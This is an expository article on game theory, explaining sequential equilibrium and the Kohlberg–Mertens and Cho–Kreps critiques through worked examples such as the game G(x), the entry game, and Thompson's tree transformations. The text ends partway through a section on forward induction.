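# Why sequential equilibrium fails invariance and admissibility: the critiques of Kohlberg and Mertens and of Cho and Kreps

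## Sequential equilibrium, game trees and payoff tables

Sequential equilibrium is a solution concept in game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. It applies to games that unfold over time and requires the players' plans to be credible, meaning that each player would carry out their plan at every point where they might have to move, including points the game won't reach if everyone follows the plans. Kreps and Wilson (1982) proposed it in *Sequential Equilibria*, and it became the standard test of credibility in economic theory.

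Sequential equilibrium drew serious criticism within five years. Elon Kohlberg and Jean-François Mertens argued in 1986 that redrawing a game's tree can change its sequential equilibria even when every player's decision problem stays the same (a failure of *invariance*). They also argued that a sequential equilibrium can include strategies that never do better than some alternative and sometimes do worse (a failure of *admissibility*). In 1987 In-Koo Cho and David Kreps, who had co-invented the concept, objected that it allows far-fetched beliefs about why someone made an unexpected move.

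### Trees, plans and tables

A game tree, or *extensive form*, describes a game move by move. It starts from a single point, branches wherever someone moves, and ends at points that give each player a payoff. A payoff is a number measuring how much the player wants that ending, and players try to maximize their expected payoff. In a pair such as (2, 5), the first number is player 1's payoff. Chance events, such as a deal of cards, are branching points with fixed probabilities.

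When a player cannot tell which of several points the game has reached, those points form one *information set*. The player must have the same moves available at all of them. Otherwise, as Hillas and Kohlberg (1996) point out in *Foundations of Strategic Equilibrium*, the player could use the available moves to tell the points apart. The theory also assumes *perfect recall*, which means that players never forget what they once knew or did.

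A *pure strategy* specifies one move at every information set the player owns, including those that the player's own earlier moves rule out. In a small game from Hillas and Kohlberg, player 1 can end the game at once with T, for payoffs (2, 5), or play B. After B, player 2 can end the game with L, for (0, 0), or play R. After R, player 1 chooses U, for (4, 1), or D, for (−1, −1). Player 1 has four pure strategies, TU, TD, BU and BD, though the second letter has no effect if she plays T.

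The *normal form* is the table of payoffs for every combination of pure strategies. Here TU and TD give identical rows, so one row can stand for both:

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **BU** | 0, 0 | 4, 1 |
| **T** (TU or TD) | 2, 5 | 2, 5 |
| **BD** | 0, 0 | −1, −1 |

Players may also randomise. A *mixed strategy* is a lottery over whole plans, while a *behavioural strategy* is a separate lottery at each information set. Suppose player 1 plays B with probability 1/2 and, if she gets to move again, plays U with probability 3/4. The equivalent mixed strategy puts 1/2 on T, 3/8 on BU and 1/8 on BD. Harold Kuhn proved in 1953 that, under perfect recall, for any mixed strategy some behavioural strategy gives every end point the same probability, whatever the opponents do. A mixed strategy can represent actual randomising, but van Damme (2002) notes in *Strategic Equilibrium* that it can equally represent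 what the other players expect.

A *Nash equilibrium* is a combination of strategies in which each player's strategy is a best reply to the others'. John Nash proved that every finite game has at least one if players may use mixed strategies. The table above has two in pure strategies. At (BU, R) player 1 gets 4, and neither player can gain by switching. At (T, L) player 1 gets 2 and would get 0 by playing B. Player 2 gets 5 whichever strategy he chooses, because he never gets to move.

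One strategy *strictly dominates* another if it gives a higher payoff against everything the opponents might do. T strictly dominates BD, since 2 is greater than both 0 and −1. One strategy *weakly dominates* another if it never gives a lower payoff and sometimes gives a higher one. BU weakly dominates BD because they give the same payoff against L and BU gives a higher one against R. In both definitions, the dominating strategy may be a mixture. A rational player would not choose a strictly dominated strategy under any expectation about the opponents' play, so no Nash equilibrium contains one. Weakly dominated strategies are harder to rule out, because a player who is certain that the cases where such a strategy does worse will not arise loses nothing by using it.

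### Empty threats and subgame perfection

Reinhard Selten pointed out in 1965 that some Nash equilibria of game trees depend on threats that nobody would carry out. In van Damme's example, a firm decides whether to open in a town where a chain store already trades. If it does, the store's owner can acquiesce or start a price war.

```
Entrant --- Stay out -------------------------> (1, 3)
   |
   +------- Enter ---> Owner --- Acquiesce ---> (3, 1)
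                            \--- Fight -------> (0, 0)
```

| | Acquiesce | Fight |
|---|---|---|
| **Stay out** | 1, 3 | 1, 3 |
| **Enter** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |

(Enter, Acquiesce) is a Nash equilibrium. (Stay out, Fight) is also one, because an entrant who expects a fight gets 1 by staying out and 0 by entering, and if the entrant stays out, planning to fight doesn't lower the owner's payoff. The threat does not have to be certain. If the owner plans to fight with probability f, the entrant's expected payoff from entering is 3(1 − f). This is at most 1 when f is at least 2/3, so every such f gives a Nash equilibrium in which the entrant stays out. But an owner who actually faced an entrant would acquiesce, since acquiescing gives the owner 1 and fighting gives 0, and the entrant can predict this.

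Selten's remedy uses *subgames*. A subgame is a part of the tree that begins at a single point and cuts through no information set, so the players could treat it as a game of its own. A *subgame-perfect* equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium that also induces a Nash equilibrium in every subgame. In the entry game, the owner's decision is a subgame with one player, and its only equilibrium is Acquiesce, so (Enter, Acquiesce) is the only subgame-perfect equilibrium. The general method is *backward induction*, which starts at the ends of the tree, replaces each subgame with the payoffs of one of its equilibria, and works towards the root. This method always produces a solution, so every finite tree has at least one subgame-perfect equilibrium.

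A simpler rule, banning weakly dominated strategies, also removes the threat in the entry game, because Acquiesce weakly dominates Fight. This rule and subgame perfection give different results in Hillas and Kohlberg's three-move game. Neither T nor L is weakly dominated there, so (T, L) survives the ban. But player 1 would choose U at her last move. Player 2 foresees this and chooses R, which gives 1, over L, which gives 0. Player 1 foresees that choice and prefers B to T, so only (BU, R) is subgame perfect.

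Some people doubt backward induction, including Selten. In 1978 he imagined the owner facing one potential entrant after another in a finite series of towns. The owner will acquiesce in the last town, so fighting in the town before it deters nobody. The same reasoning applies to each earlier town, so the owner acquiesces in all of them. Many people who accept each step still expect the owner to fight early on. Van Damme attributes this discomfort to an assumption of persistent rationality, which sequential equilibrium retains and under which players still expect sensible behaviour from somebody who has just done something the theory rules out.

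### Beliefs where play was not supposed to go

Subgame perfection rules out equilibria only when the tree contains proper subgames, and hidden moves can leave a tree with none. Hillas and Kohlberg show this with a game in which player 1 chooses T, M or B. T ends the game with payoffs (2, 5). Player 2 learns whether she played T, but he cannot tell M from B. If he answers L, the payoffs are (5, 1) after M and (4, 1) after B. If he answers R, both players get 0 in either case.

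R is an empty threat, like the price war. But player 2's two decision points lie in one information set, so no subgame begins at either of them, and the only subgame is the whole game. The Nash equilibrium (T, R) is therefore subgame perfect. Manea (2016) observes in *Equilibrium Refinements* that the same thing happens in the large class of games where chance first gives a player private information. In these games the only subgame is often the whole game, in which case subgame perfection adds nothing to Nash equilibrium.

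Kreps and Wilson dealt with this by making beliefs part of the equilibrium. They define an *assessment* as a pair (σ, μ), where σ is a behavioural strategy for each player and μ assigns to every information set a probability distribution over the points in it. This distribution describes what the player who moves there thinks has happened. A sequential equilibrium is an assessment that meets two conditions.

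*Sequential rationality* requires every player to act optimally from every information set onwards, given the beliefs there and the other players' strategies. If u(σ | h, μ) is the expected payoff of the player who moves at information set h, calculated as if the game started at h with probabilities μ, then no alternative strategy of that player may give a higher u at any h, including those that play is not expected to reach. In the game with two ways in, L gives player 2 a payoff of 1 at both points and R gives him 0. No belief can justify R, so he plays L and player 1 plays M.

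*Consistency* ties the beliefs to the strategies. If play reaches h with positive probability under σ, Bayes' rule fixes the belief in each point x of h:

μ(x) = (probability of reaching x) / (probability of reaching h).

At an information set that σ never reaches, Bayes' rule gives zero divided by zero. Kreps and Wilson solved this problem with *trembles*, small probabilities placed on moves that the equilibrium does not prescribe. They used sequences of strategy profiles σ¹, σ², … that are *completely mixed*, meaning that every move at every information set has positive probability. Play can then reach every part of the tree, so Bayes' rule yields a unique set of beliefs μᵏ for each σᵏ. The assessment (σ, μ) is consistent if, for some such sequence, σᵏ converges to σ and μᵏ converges to μ.

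Consistency requires only one suitable sequence of trembles, and it doesn't restrict which mistakes are likelier than others, as long as they all vanish in the limit. It does require beliefs to be coherent across information sets. If two players must both interpret the same unexpected move and have the same evidence about it, they must interpret it in the same way. Manea asks why different players should share a theory about something that was not supposed to happen, and answers that equilibrium analysis already assumes they share their expectations about everything else.

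Every finite game with perfect recall has a sequential equilibrium, and every sequential equilibrium is subgame perfect. But the consistency condition has never been popular. *A Characterization of Sequential Equilibrium through ε-Perfect γ-Sequential Equilibrium* (Cao and Dang, 2025) collects some of the complaints, including Kreps's remark that "a lot of bodies are buried" in it and Martin Osborne and Ariel Rubinstein's description of it as a rather opaque technical assumption. The original motivation for consistency was that a surprised player adopts a new hypothesis about the strategies in use and derives beliefs from it. Kreps and Wilson claimed that consistent beliefs always have this property, which they called structural consistency. *Structural Consistency, Consistency, and Sequential Rationality* (Kreps and Ramey, 1987) refuted the claim with a counterexample in which some consistent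 beliefs fit no single alternative hypothesis.

Opinions differ on how much this matters. Hillas and Kohlberg call the old justification "fatally flawed" but think that later work by Kohlberg and Philip Reny provides a natural replacement. Van Damme doubts that the lost property was worth having. He argues that rational players who can foresee the course of the game would have no reason to reconsider their strategies halfway through, and that a player who did come to believe that a new set of strategies was being played should optimise against those rather than the old ones.

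### What "generic" means

Several theorems about sequential equilibrium hold only *generically*, which means that, for a given tree, they hold for all end-point payoffs except those in a negligible set. The entry game has three end points and two players, so each choice of payoffs is a point in a six-dimensional space. The negligible set typically has a lower dimension than the space of all payoffs. An example is the set of payoffs with an exact tie.

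Kreps and Wilson proved that generic games have only finitely many Nash equilibrium *outcomes*, which are probability distributions over end points. The entry game has infinitely many Nash equilibria, one for each f from 2/3 upwards and one more, but only two equilibrium outcomes. The entrant either stays out or enters and meets no resistance. In generic games, sequential equilibria also coincide with Selten's *perfect equilibria*, which require each move to be optimal against the trembles themselves, not only in the limit.

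The payoffs that vary are those in the tree, which limits how the table can change. The row for Stay out contains (1, 3) twice because both cells come from the same end point, so no change to the tree's payoffs can break that tie. Acquiesce therefore still weakly dominates Fight after small changes to all six numbers, although in a table of random numbers, one strategy would almost never weakly dominate another without also strictly dominating it.

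### The game G(x)

Kohlberg and Mertens based their argument on a family of games, G(x), in which the number x can vary. The tree has the same shape as in the game with two ways in, but player 2's best reply now depends on his beliefs.

```
Player 1 --- T ---------------------------> (2, 2)
   |
   +-------- M ---> Player 2 --- L -------> (3, 3)
   |                   :    \--- R -------> (x, 0)
   |                   :
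   +-------- B ---> Player 2 --- L -------> (0, 0)
                            \--- R -------> (1, 1)
```

The dotted line joins the two points of player 2's single information set. The table is:

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **T** | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| **M** | 3, 3 | x, 0 |
| **B** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

One sequential equilibrium is (M, L), in which player 1 plays M, player 2 answers L, and both get 3, the highest payoff in the game. Play reaches player 2's information set, so by Bayes' rule he is certain that player 1 chose M, and L is his best reply. This is an equilibrium for every x up to 2 and for larger values too, because x does not affect player 1's choice when he expects L.

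The other candidate is (T, R), in which player 1 ends the game and player 2 would play R if called on. Let p be the probability player 2 assigns to B if he gets to move. His expected payoff is then 3(1 − p) from L and p from R, so R is optimal exactly when p is at least 3/4.

Can he consistently hold such a belief? Let player 1 play T, M and B with probabilities 1 − 10ε, ε and 9ε, where ε is small and positive, and let player 2 play L with probability ε and R with probability 1 − ε. As ε shrinks to zero, these strategies converge to (T, R). At every step, Bayes' rule gives

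p = 9ε / (ε + 9ε) = 9/10.

The limiting belief is therefore 9/10 too, which is above 3/4. At this belief, R gives player 2 an expected payoff of 0.9 and L gives 0.3. Player 1, expecting R, gets 2 from T, x from M and 1 from B, so T is optimal whenever x ≤ 2. Both conditions then hold, and (T, R) is a sequential equilibrium. When x exceeds 2, M gives player 1 more than T against either reply, and only (M, L) remains a sequential equilibrium.

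For x below 2 there are also mixed versions of the second equilibrium. If p = 3/4, player 2 is indifferent and may play L with some probability q, as long as player 1 does not prefer M to T, which requires 3q + x(1 − q) ≤ 2. The largest possible q is 2/3 when x = 0 and 1/2 when x = 1. In all of these equilibria, player 1 plays T and both players get 2.

The outcome depends on the ratio of the trembles. If they are swapped, so that M has probability 9ε and B has ε, p falls to 1/10. L is then worth 2.7 to player 2 and R only 0.1, so he plays L, and player 1 switches from T to M. Choosing the ratio can produce any p strictly between 0 and 1, and letting one tremble vanish faster than the other produces p = 0 or p = 1. Kreps and Ramey's difficulty does not arise here, because each of these beliefs fits a single alternative hypothesis about player 1, namely that she plays M with probability 1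 − p and B with probability p.

In *Agnostic Sequential Rationality*, Milchtaich (2026) objects mainly to this freedom, using a game of nearly the same form. He argues that if player 2 could just as reasonably hold a different belief, the equilibrium should not exclude the move favoured by that belief. He proposes keeping only strategy profiles that are sequentially rational under every consistent belief. In G(x), (T, R) fails this stricter test and (M, L) passes it, though in some games no profile passes.

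A more specific reason to distrust (T, R) is that player 2 can justify R only by believing that player 1 is at least three times as likely to have played B as M. T strictly dominates B, since T pays player 1 a sure 2 and B pays at most 1, whereas M could have paid her 3. Consistency allows this belief because its restrictions come from the structure of the tree and do not depend on payoffs, a point Milchtaich makes about sequential equilibrium in general. When x is below 2, a small change in how the tree presents player 1's choice eliminates (T, R), and when x = 2, M weakly dominates T, which player 1 plays in this equilibrium.

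## How redrawing the tree changes the sequential equilibria

Suppose that 1 < x ≤ 2 and that player 1 makes her choice in G(x) in two steps instead of one. She first chooses between T and C (continue). If she continues, she chooses between M and B. Player 2 then learns that she continued, but not whether she chose M or B.

```
Player 1 --- T -------------------------------------------> (2, 2)
   |
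   +-------- C ---> Player 1 --- M ---> Player 2 --- L ---> (3, 3)
                       |                   :    \--- R ---> (x, 0)
                       |                   :
                       +-------- B ---> Player 2 --- L ---> (0, 0)

\--- R ---> (1, 1)
```

Player 1 learns nothing between her two choices, and the same three courses of action are open to her as before. Player 2 has the same information, and the tree has the same five end points. The normal form changes only because a pure strategy that starts with T must now also include a plan for the choice between M and B, so T appears twice:

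| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **TM** | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| **TB** | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| **CM** | 3, 3 | x, 0 |
| **CB** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Without the duplicate row, this is the table of the original game. The sequential equilibria are different, however. Consider player 1's second choice, and let q be the probability that player 2 plays L. M pays her 3q + x(1 − q) and B pays her 1 − q, so M is better by

3q + (x − 1)(1 − q).

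This is positive for every q because x is greater than 1. Sequential rationality therefore requires her to plan to play M, even in an equilibrium where she plays T and never reaches the second choice.

Her plan determines what player 2 must believe. Let player 1 continue with probability c and then play B with probability δ, where both numbers are positive. If player 2 gets to move, Bayes' rule gives the probability of B as

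p = cδ / c = δ.

The probability of continuing cancels, so player 2's belief does not depend on how unlikely he was to move. As the trembles vanish, δ goes to 0, because player 1's strategy after continuing is M. Player 2 is then certain of M and plays L, which gives him 3, while R gives him 0. Player 1 anticipates this and continues, since M followed by L gives her 3 and T gives her 2. The only sequential equilibrium is therefore (CM, L), which rules out (T, R) and the mixed equilibria in which player 1 plays T.

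The split has no such effect when x is 1 or less. B is then at least as good as M against R, so player 1 can plan to play B, player 2 can plan to play R, and T remains player 1's best first move. To extend their argument to x = 0, Kohlberg and Mertens needed a different redrawing, one that adds a lottery.

### What the split changes

In the original tree, (T, R) relied on trembles that gave M probability ε and B probability 9ε. Player 1 can produce the same probabilities in the new tree by continuing with probability 10ε and then playing M with probability 1/10 and B with probability 9/10. But 1/10 and 9/10 don't shrink with ε, so in the limit they are her strategy at the second choice, and that strategy is irrational because M is strictly better than B there. The original tree allowed the 9-to-1 ratio because M and B were both mistakes whose probabilities went to zero, and sequential rationality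 doesn't restrict the relative probabilities of mistakes.

Osborne and Rubinstein (1994), in *Extensive Games with Imperfect Information*, explain the difference similarly. When player 1 chooses among three moves at once, her strategy describes only the move she makes and gives no relative probabilities for the others. When she chooses in two steps, her strategy also describes what player 2 should expect if she departs from her first move, and this part must be rational.

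The effect also depends on which moves the split groups together. Player 1 could first decide whether to play M and, if not, choose between T and B, or first decide whether to play B and, if not, choose between T and M. Both versions reduce to the same three-way choice, and (T, R) is a sequential equilibrium in both. A player who plans on T can reach M or B only by mistake, and in these two trees the mistakes occur at different information sets, so consistency doesn't restrict their relative probabilities. Player 2's beliefs have to reflect player 1's preference between M and B only in the version where player 1 chooses directly between those two moves.

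Subgame perfection has the same weakness. The original tree's only subgame is the whole game, so (T, R) is subgame perfect. In the split tree, a subgame begins at player 1's second choice. M strictly dominates B in that subgame, so its only Nash equilibrium is (M, L), which rules out (T, R).

### Other payoffs and other refinements

When x is strictly between 1 and 2, the example does not depend on a coincidence in the payoffs. Take x = 1.5. In the original tree, T gives player 1 a higher payoff than M or B if player 2 plays R, and R is player 2's better reply if he is certain that player 1 chose B. In the split tree, M gives player 1 a higher payoff than B against either reply, L is player 2's better reply to M, and M followed by L gives player 1 a higher payoff than T. Each of these inequalities holds by at least 0.5, so raising or lowering each of the ten payoffs by up to 0.2 reverses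 none of them. The failure therefore occurs throughout a region of the ten-dimensional space of payoffs, and it isn't one of the special cases that generic results leave out. A tie arises only at x = 2, where T and M give player 1 the same payoff if player 2 plays R.

Hillas and Kohlberg give a second pair of trees with the same two shapes. T ends the game with payoffs (3, 5), and the other payoffs are:

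| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **M** | 2, 0 | 4, 1 |
| **B** | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |

If player 1 chooses among all three moves at once, (T, L) is a sequential equilibrium. L is optimal for player 2 if player 2 believes that B is at least as likely as M, and player 1, expecting L, gets 3 from T, 2 from M and 1 from B. If player 1 first chooses between T and continuing, M strictly dominates B at her second choice. Player 2 therefore believes that she chose M and plays R, so player 1 continues and the payoffs are (4, 1).

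In G(x), both players do better in the equilibrium that survives the split. Here player 2's payoff falls from 5 to 1, so the split doesn't always select the equilibrium that is better for both players. Player 2 also loses from the split in a pair of trees in Osborne and Rubinstein's chapter. A sequential equilibrium with payoffs (3, 3) exists when player 1 makes a single choice, but only (5, 1) remains after the split.

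Replacing sequential equilibrium with perfect equilibrium or *quasi-perfect equilibrium* doesn't help. Hillas and Kohlberg point out that, in both of their trees, these concepts give the same results as sequential equilibrium. Quasi-perfect equilibrium is van Damme's variant of perfect equilibrium, in which players allow for the other players' trembles but not for their own later ones.

The same is true of G(x) when x is strictly between 1 and 2. If player 2 trembles from R to L with probability ε, M gives player 1 a payoff of x + (3 − x)ε in the original tree. This is less than 2 when ε is small, so T is optimal against the trembles as well as in the limit. In the split tree, M gives a higher payoff than B against every mixture of L and R, so no choice of trembles can support (T, R). The two refinements improve on sequential equilibrium at x = 2, where M gives 2 + ε and they rule out (T,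 R) in both trees.

Most of this was predictable from the generic results. Sequential and perfect equilibria coincide for generic payoffs, and *Axiomatic Equilibrium Selection* (2025) notes that generically all sequential equilibria are also quasi-perfect. A failure that occurs throughout a region of payoffs must therefore affect all three concepts.

### Six ways to redraw a tree

Turning the split tree back into the original is an example of *coalescing*, which merges two successive choices by one player. Coalescing is legitimate only if the player learns nothing between the two choices. In the three-move game of the previous section, player 1 chooses B and later U or D, but one cannot merge those choices directly because she sees player 2's move before choosing between U and D.

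Coalescing is one of six transformations that, according to Kohlberg and Mertens, leave every player's decision problem unchanged:

| Transformation | What changes in the tree | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Coalescing of moves | Two successive choices by one player become one | "T or C, then M or B" becomes "T, M or B" |
| Inflation and deflation | Information sets split or merge where a player's memory of their own moves already separates the points | A driver turns left or right and later stops at an inn on either road; one information set covers both inns, since the driver remembers the turn |
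| Addition of a superfluous move | A player gets a choice that affects no payoff and gives nobody new information | After T in G(x), player 2 still chooses L or R, without knowing that she played T, and the payoffs are (2, 2) either way |
| Interchange of moves | Two moves swap places when the later mover doesn't see the earlier move | After C, player 2 chooses L or R first, and player 1 chooses M or B without seeing his choice |
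| Removal of a final chance move | Expected payoffs replace a chance event at the end of the game | (2, 1) replaces a fair coin toss between (4, 0) and (0, 2) |
| Addition or deletion of a lottery | A player gains or loses a move that randomises between other available moves | Player 1 gets a fourth move, which plays T if a coin lands heads and M if it lands tails |

The first four come from F. B. Thompson's 1952 paper for the RAND Corporation, *Equivalence of Games in Extensive Form*. Kohlberg and Mertens added the other two to cover games with chance moves. In *Behavioral Equivalence of Extensive Game Structures*, Battigalli, Leonetti and Maccheroni (2019) describe these two as essentially coalescing and superfluous moves for the chance player.

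Like coalescing, adding a superfluous move can affect sequential equilibrium. In the entry game, a chain-store owner threatens a price war. With a superfluous move added, the owner chooses between acquiescing and fighting without learning whether the entrant came in. If the entrant stayed out, the payoffs are (1, 3) whichever the owner chooses.

In the equilibrium (Stay out, Fight), play now always reaches the owner's information set, and by Bayes' rule he is certain that the entrant stayed out. Given that belief, both moves give him a payoff of 3, so Fight is sequentially rational. The empty threat that subgame perfection ruled out in the original tree is therefore part of a sequential equilibrium in the redrawn tree.

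Redrawing the tree can therefore create a sequential equilibrium as well as destroy one. Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger observe in *Reduced Normal Forms Are Not Extensive Forms* that both can happen with every known refinement defined on the tree.

### The reduced normal form

All six transformations preserve the *reduced normal form*. This is the normal form after removing every pure strategy that gives all players the same payoffs as another strategy, or as a mixture of others, whatever the opponents do. In the split version of G(x), this removes one of the two T rows. It would also remove the coin-toss move listed in the table of transformations, because its payoffs are the averages of those in the T and M rows. Against L, both players get 2.5. Against R, player 1 gets (2 + x)/2 and player 2 gets 1.

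A solution concept satisfies *invariance* if it gives the same solutions, up to the names of strategies, for all games with the same reduced normal form. Some authors use the pure-strategy reduced normal form, which merges exact duplicates but keeps strategies that match a mixture of others. This version is enough for G(x) and the split tree. The broader version, which removes those strategies too, is needed if the permitted changes include lotteries.

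Each transformation preserves the reduced normal form, and de Bruin (1999), in *Game Transformations and Game Equivalence*, gives a uniform proof for all six. Conversely, Thompson proved that if two finite games without chance moves have the same pure-strategy reduced normal form, some finite sequence of his four transformations turns one tree into the other. The theorem requires that no information set contain two points on the same path through the tree. Norman Dalkey's 1953 work on equivalent patterns of information belongs to the same line of research and is especially relevant to inflation and deflation. Kohlberg and Mertens extended Thompson's result to games with chance moves.

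The three-move game, in which player 1 chooses T or B, player 2 answers B with L or R, and player 1 answers R with U or D, shows how such a sequence can work. Four steps turn its tree into one where both players choose their whole strategies at once:

1. Add a superfluous move. Player 1 now chooses between U and D after L too, where both pay (0, 0), and she no longer sees whether player 2 played L or R.
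2. Interchange the moves. Since player 1 doesn't see player 2's move, she can choose between U and D before he chooses between L and R.
3. Coalesce player 1's two choices into a single choice among T, BU and BD.
4. Add another superfluous move, so that player 2 chooses between L and R even after T, without knowing what player 1 did.

In the original tree, backward induction leaves only (BU, R). The first step of the redrawing brings back the rejected equilibrium, in which player 1 plays T and player 2 plans to play L. If player 2 plans to play L, player 1 is certain at her new information set that he has done so. U and D then both give her 0, so she can plan to play D. Given that plan, L is optimal for player 2, because it gives him 0 and R gives him −1. Since player 1 expects L, she prefers T, which gives her 2, to B, which gives her 0.

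After the fourth step, each player has a single information set, and play always reaches it. Bayes' rule then fixes every belief, and sequential rationality requires only that each player's strategy be a best reply. Every Nash equilibrium is therefore sequential in this tree. The same construction works for any finite game, so every Nash equilibrium of such a game is a sequential equilibrium of some tree with the same normal form.

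### Which transformations the criticism needs

Elmes and Reny (1994) dispute Thompson's list in *On the Strategic Equivalence of Extensive Form Games*, arguing that inflation and deflation can change a game's strategic features. The transformation can turn a game with perfect recall into one without it. In the driver example, the merged information set contains points that follow different turns, so the tree no longer shows that the driver remembers which way they went. Sequential equilibrium assumes perfect recall, so a criticism of it would be less convincing if the argument had to rely on trees without perfect recall.

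Elmes and Reny showed that coalescing, interchange and a modified version of the superfluous move are enough to connect any two finite trees that have perfect recall and the same reduced normal form, while preserving perfect recall at every step. In *The strategic equivalence of extensive form games revisited*, Kasberger (2013) reached the same result in a different mathematical framework. Battigalli and colleagues prefer the version of the theorem that preserves perfect recall because they think a game tree should describe the rules, and they regard memory as a characteristic of the player.

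A payoff table also doesn't show why two cells match. Both strategy combinations may lead to the same ending, or they may lead to different endings with the same payoffs. Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger illustrate the difference with a tree shaped like the three-move game, writing in each cell the ending that play reaches instead of the payoffs. The reduced table then has three rows, two columns and four different endings, and they prove that no tree has exactly this table as its normal form.

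We can prove this by considering who moves first. Player 2 has two strategies, so he can have only one decision point, with two moves. Player 1 has three strategies, so she can have only one decision point, with three moves. If player 1 moves first, two of her moves must end the game immediately, because there are only four endings. Two rows of the table would then each have the same ending in every cell, but only the T row does. If player 2 moves first, one of his moves must end the game immediately, so one column would have the same ending in every cell, but neither does.

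The four-step sequence avoids this obstacle by adding end points with equal payoffs. After the third step, for instance, (BU, L) and (BD, L) lead to different end points with the same payoffs, (0, 0), and a small change in the payoffs would break the tie. Results that hold for generic payoffs may therefore fail in a redrawn tree even if they held in the original. *Axiomatic Equilibrium Selection* does not rely on the generic match between sequential and quasi-perfect equilibria because the larger games it constructs need not be generic.

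The split version of G(x) avoids both complications. It requires only coalescing, preserves perfect recall, and has the same five end points as the original tree. Battigalli and colleagues call two trees *behaviourally equivalent* if, apart from differences in labelling, the players have the same distinct plans and each combination of plans leads to the same ending. This definition does not involve payoffs. They proved that, for finite trees with perfect recall and no chance moves, two trees are behaviourally equivalent exactly when coalescing, interchange and their inverses can turn one into the other. Their trees can include truly simultaneous moves, so interchange also covers redrawing two moves as simultaneous.

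The two versions of G(x) are equivalent in this strict sense, whereas the two versions of the entry game share only a payoff table. Some solution concepts treat behaviourally equivalent strategies alike, and Battigalli and colleagues mention Reny's *explicable equilibrium* and several forms of *rationalizability* as examples. Rationalizability concepts identify the strategies that players could justify by reasoning about one another's rationality. The forms they describe require a strategy to be optimal only at information sets that the strategy allows play to reach. TM and TB both end the game before the choice between M and B, so this requirement doesn't distinguish them. TM is sequentially rational and TB is not, but this distinction arises only if the tree gives the choice between M and B its own information set.

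## Whether a solution should ignore how the tree is drawn

Splitting player 1's choice changes the sequential equilibria of G(x). This counts against sequential equilibrium only if the two trees represent the same strategic problem, and game theorists disagree about that. Selten, who introduced perfect equilibrium in 1975, held that the normal form loses information about behaviour at points the players don't expect to reach, as did Kreps and Wilson. Kohlberg and Mertens held that the normal form contains everything a rational player needs.

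### The case for the tree

For Selten and for Kreps and Wilson, credibility depends on what players would do later in the game, and a table has no later points. Hillas and Kohlberg illustrate the difference with a game in which player 1 can stop, for payoffs (5, 4), or continue. If she continues, she chooses U or D, and player 2 chooses L, C or R without seeing her choice:

| | L | C | R |
|---|---|---|---|
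| **U** | 8, 5 | 0, 0 | 6, 3 |
| **D** | 0, 0 | 7, 6 | 6, 3 |

Every equilibrium of this subgame gives player 1 at least 6, so by backward induction she continues.

Suppose both players choose their whole plans simultaneously at the start. In one equilibrium, player 1 stops and player 2 plans to play L or C with probability 1/2 each. Continuing would give player 1 an expected 4 with U and 3.5 with D. Player 2 gets 4 whatever he plans, because she stops. A ban on weakly dominated pure strategies doesn't rule out this equilibrium, because the table contains none. On Selten's view, as Hillas and Kohlberg describe it, the tree and the table are fundamentally different games, and stopping may be reasonable in the table even though unreasonable in the tree.

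### The case for the table

Kohlberg and Mertens appealed first to the theory of individual decisions, in which the presentation of a problem shouldn't matter. If player 1 knew that player 2 would play L with probability q, then G(x) would offer her three options worth 2, 3q + x(1 − q) and 1 − q. Asking her to choose in two steps couldn't change which is best. Few people would dispute this for somebody deciding alone, but player 1 has to work out q from what player 2 would believe about her, and a principle about individual decisions doesn't cover that.

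They next argued that an equilibrium solves all the players' individual problems at once. Suppose that, for any given belief about the others, each player's rational choices are the same in two games. Then any combination of choices and beliefs that gives nobody a reason to deviate in one game does the same in the other.

This is a good argument for the invariance of Nash equilibrium, but (T, R) is a Nash equilibrium in both versions of G(x). The versions differ in the beliefs that player 2 may hold after a surprise. Clark, Fudenberg and He (2022) raise the same difficulty in *Observability, Dominance, and Induction in Learning Models*. To Kohlberg and Mertens's claim that the normal form "captures all the relevant information for decision purposes", they would add "for fixed beliefs about the play of the opponents".

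A defender of the tree can therefore accept the argument and still hold that the tree affects which beliefs are reasonable. But it's hard to see why the split should affect them. In both trees, player 2 knows that player 1 chose M or B over a sure 2, and the split gives him no further evidence about which of the two she chose.

Kohlberg and Mertens also imagined a strategist who writes instructions for agents instead of playing in person. Hillas and Kohlberg argue that a single player can consider beforehand anything that would influence her during the game, and that it affects her incentives in the same way. She should therefore make the same decisions in advance as she would during play.

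This works only if she takes care over instructions that she expects nobody to use. A strategist who has settled on T loses nothing by adding "and if you do continue, play B", although someone facing that choice when x is above 1 would never play B. Hillas and Kohlberg therefore require as much care in planning ahead as in playing through the tree, so plans chosen from a table must also survive the backward-induction arguments available in the trees that share that table. Invariance then makes the theory stricter and doesn't justify stopping for (5, 4).

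### Self-enforcing plans and actual play

Hillas and Kohlberg limit the claim to plans that are *self-enforcing*, meaning that a rational player who knows the plan has no incentive to depart from it. They don't claim that people will behave in the same way however somebody presents the game. The following table shows how much room this leaves:

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **T** | 9, 9 | 0, 7 |
| **B** | 7, 0 | 8, 8 |

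Suppose we subtract 7 from player 1's payoff whenever player 2 plays L, and 7 from player 2's payoff whenever player 1 plays T. Neither player can affect their own loss, so their best replies stay the same. But (T, L) now gives each player only 2, while (B, R) still gives each 8. Hillas and Kohlberg treat the two games as equivalent because the same plans are self-enforcing in both, even though one would expect more people to play (B, R) after the change.

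This kind of equivalence goes further than invariance because the payoffs have changed. Mertens called the requirement *ordinality*, and *A general definition of perfect equilibrium* (2025) notes that he wanted every reasonable solution concept to satisfy it.

### Forward induction and the cost of invariance

Invariance has a price, which shows up in G(0). In the split tree, the subgame after player 1 continues is:

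| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **M** | 3, 3 | 0, 0 |
| **B** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Because (B, R) is an equilibrium of this subgame, the sequential equilibrium in which player 1 takes her sure payoff of 2 survives the split when x = 0. That equilibrium fits the natural principle that any solution of a subgame can be part of a solution of the game containing it.

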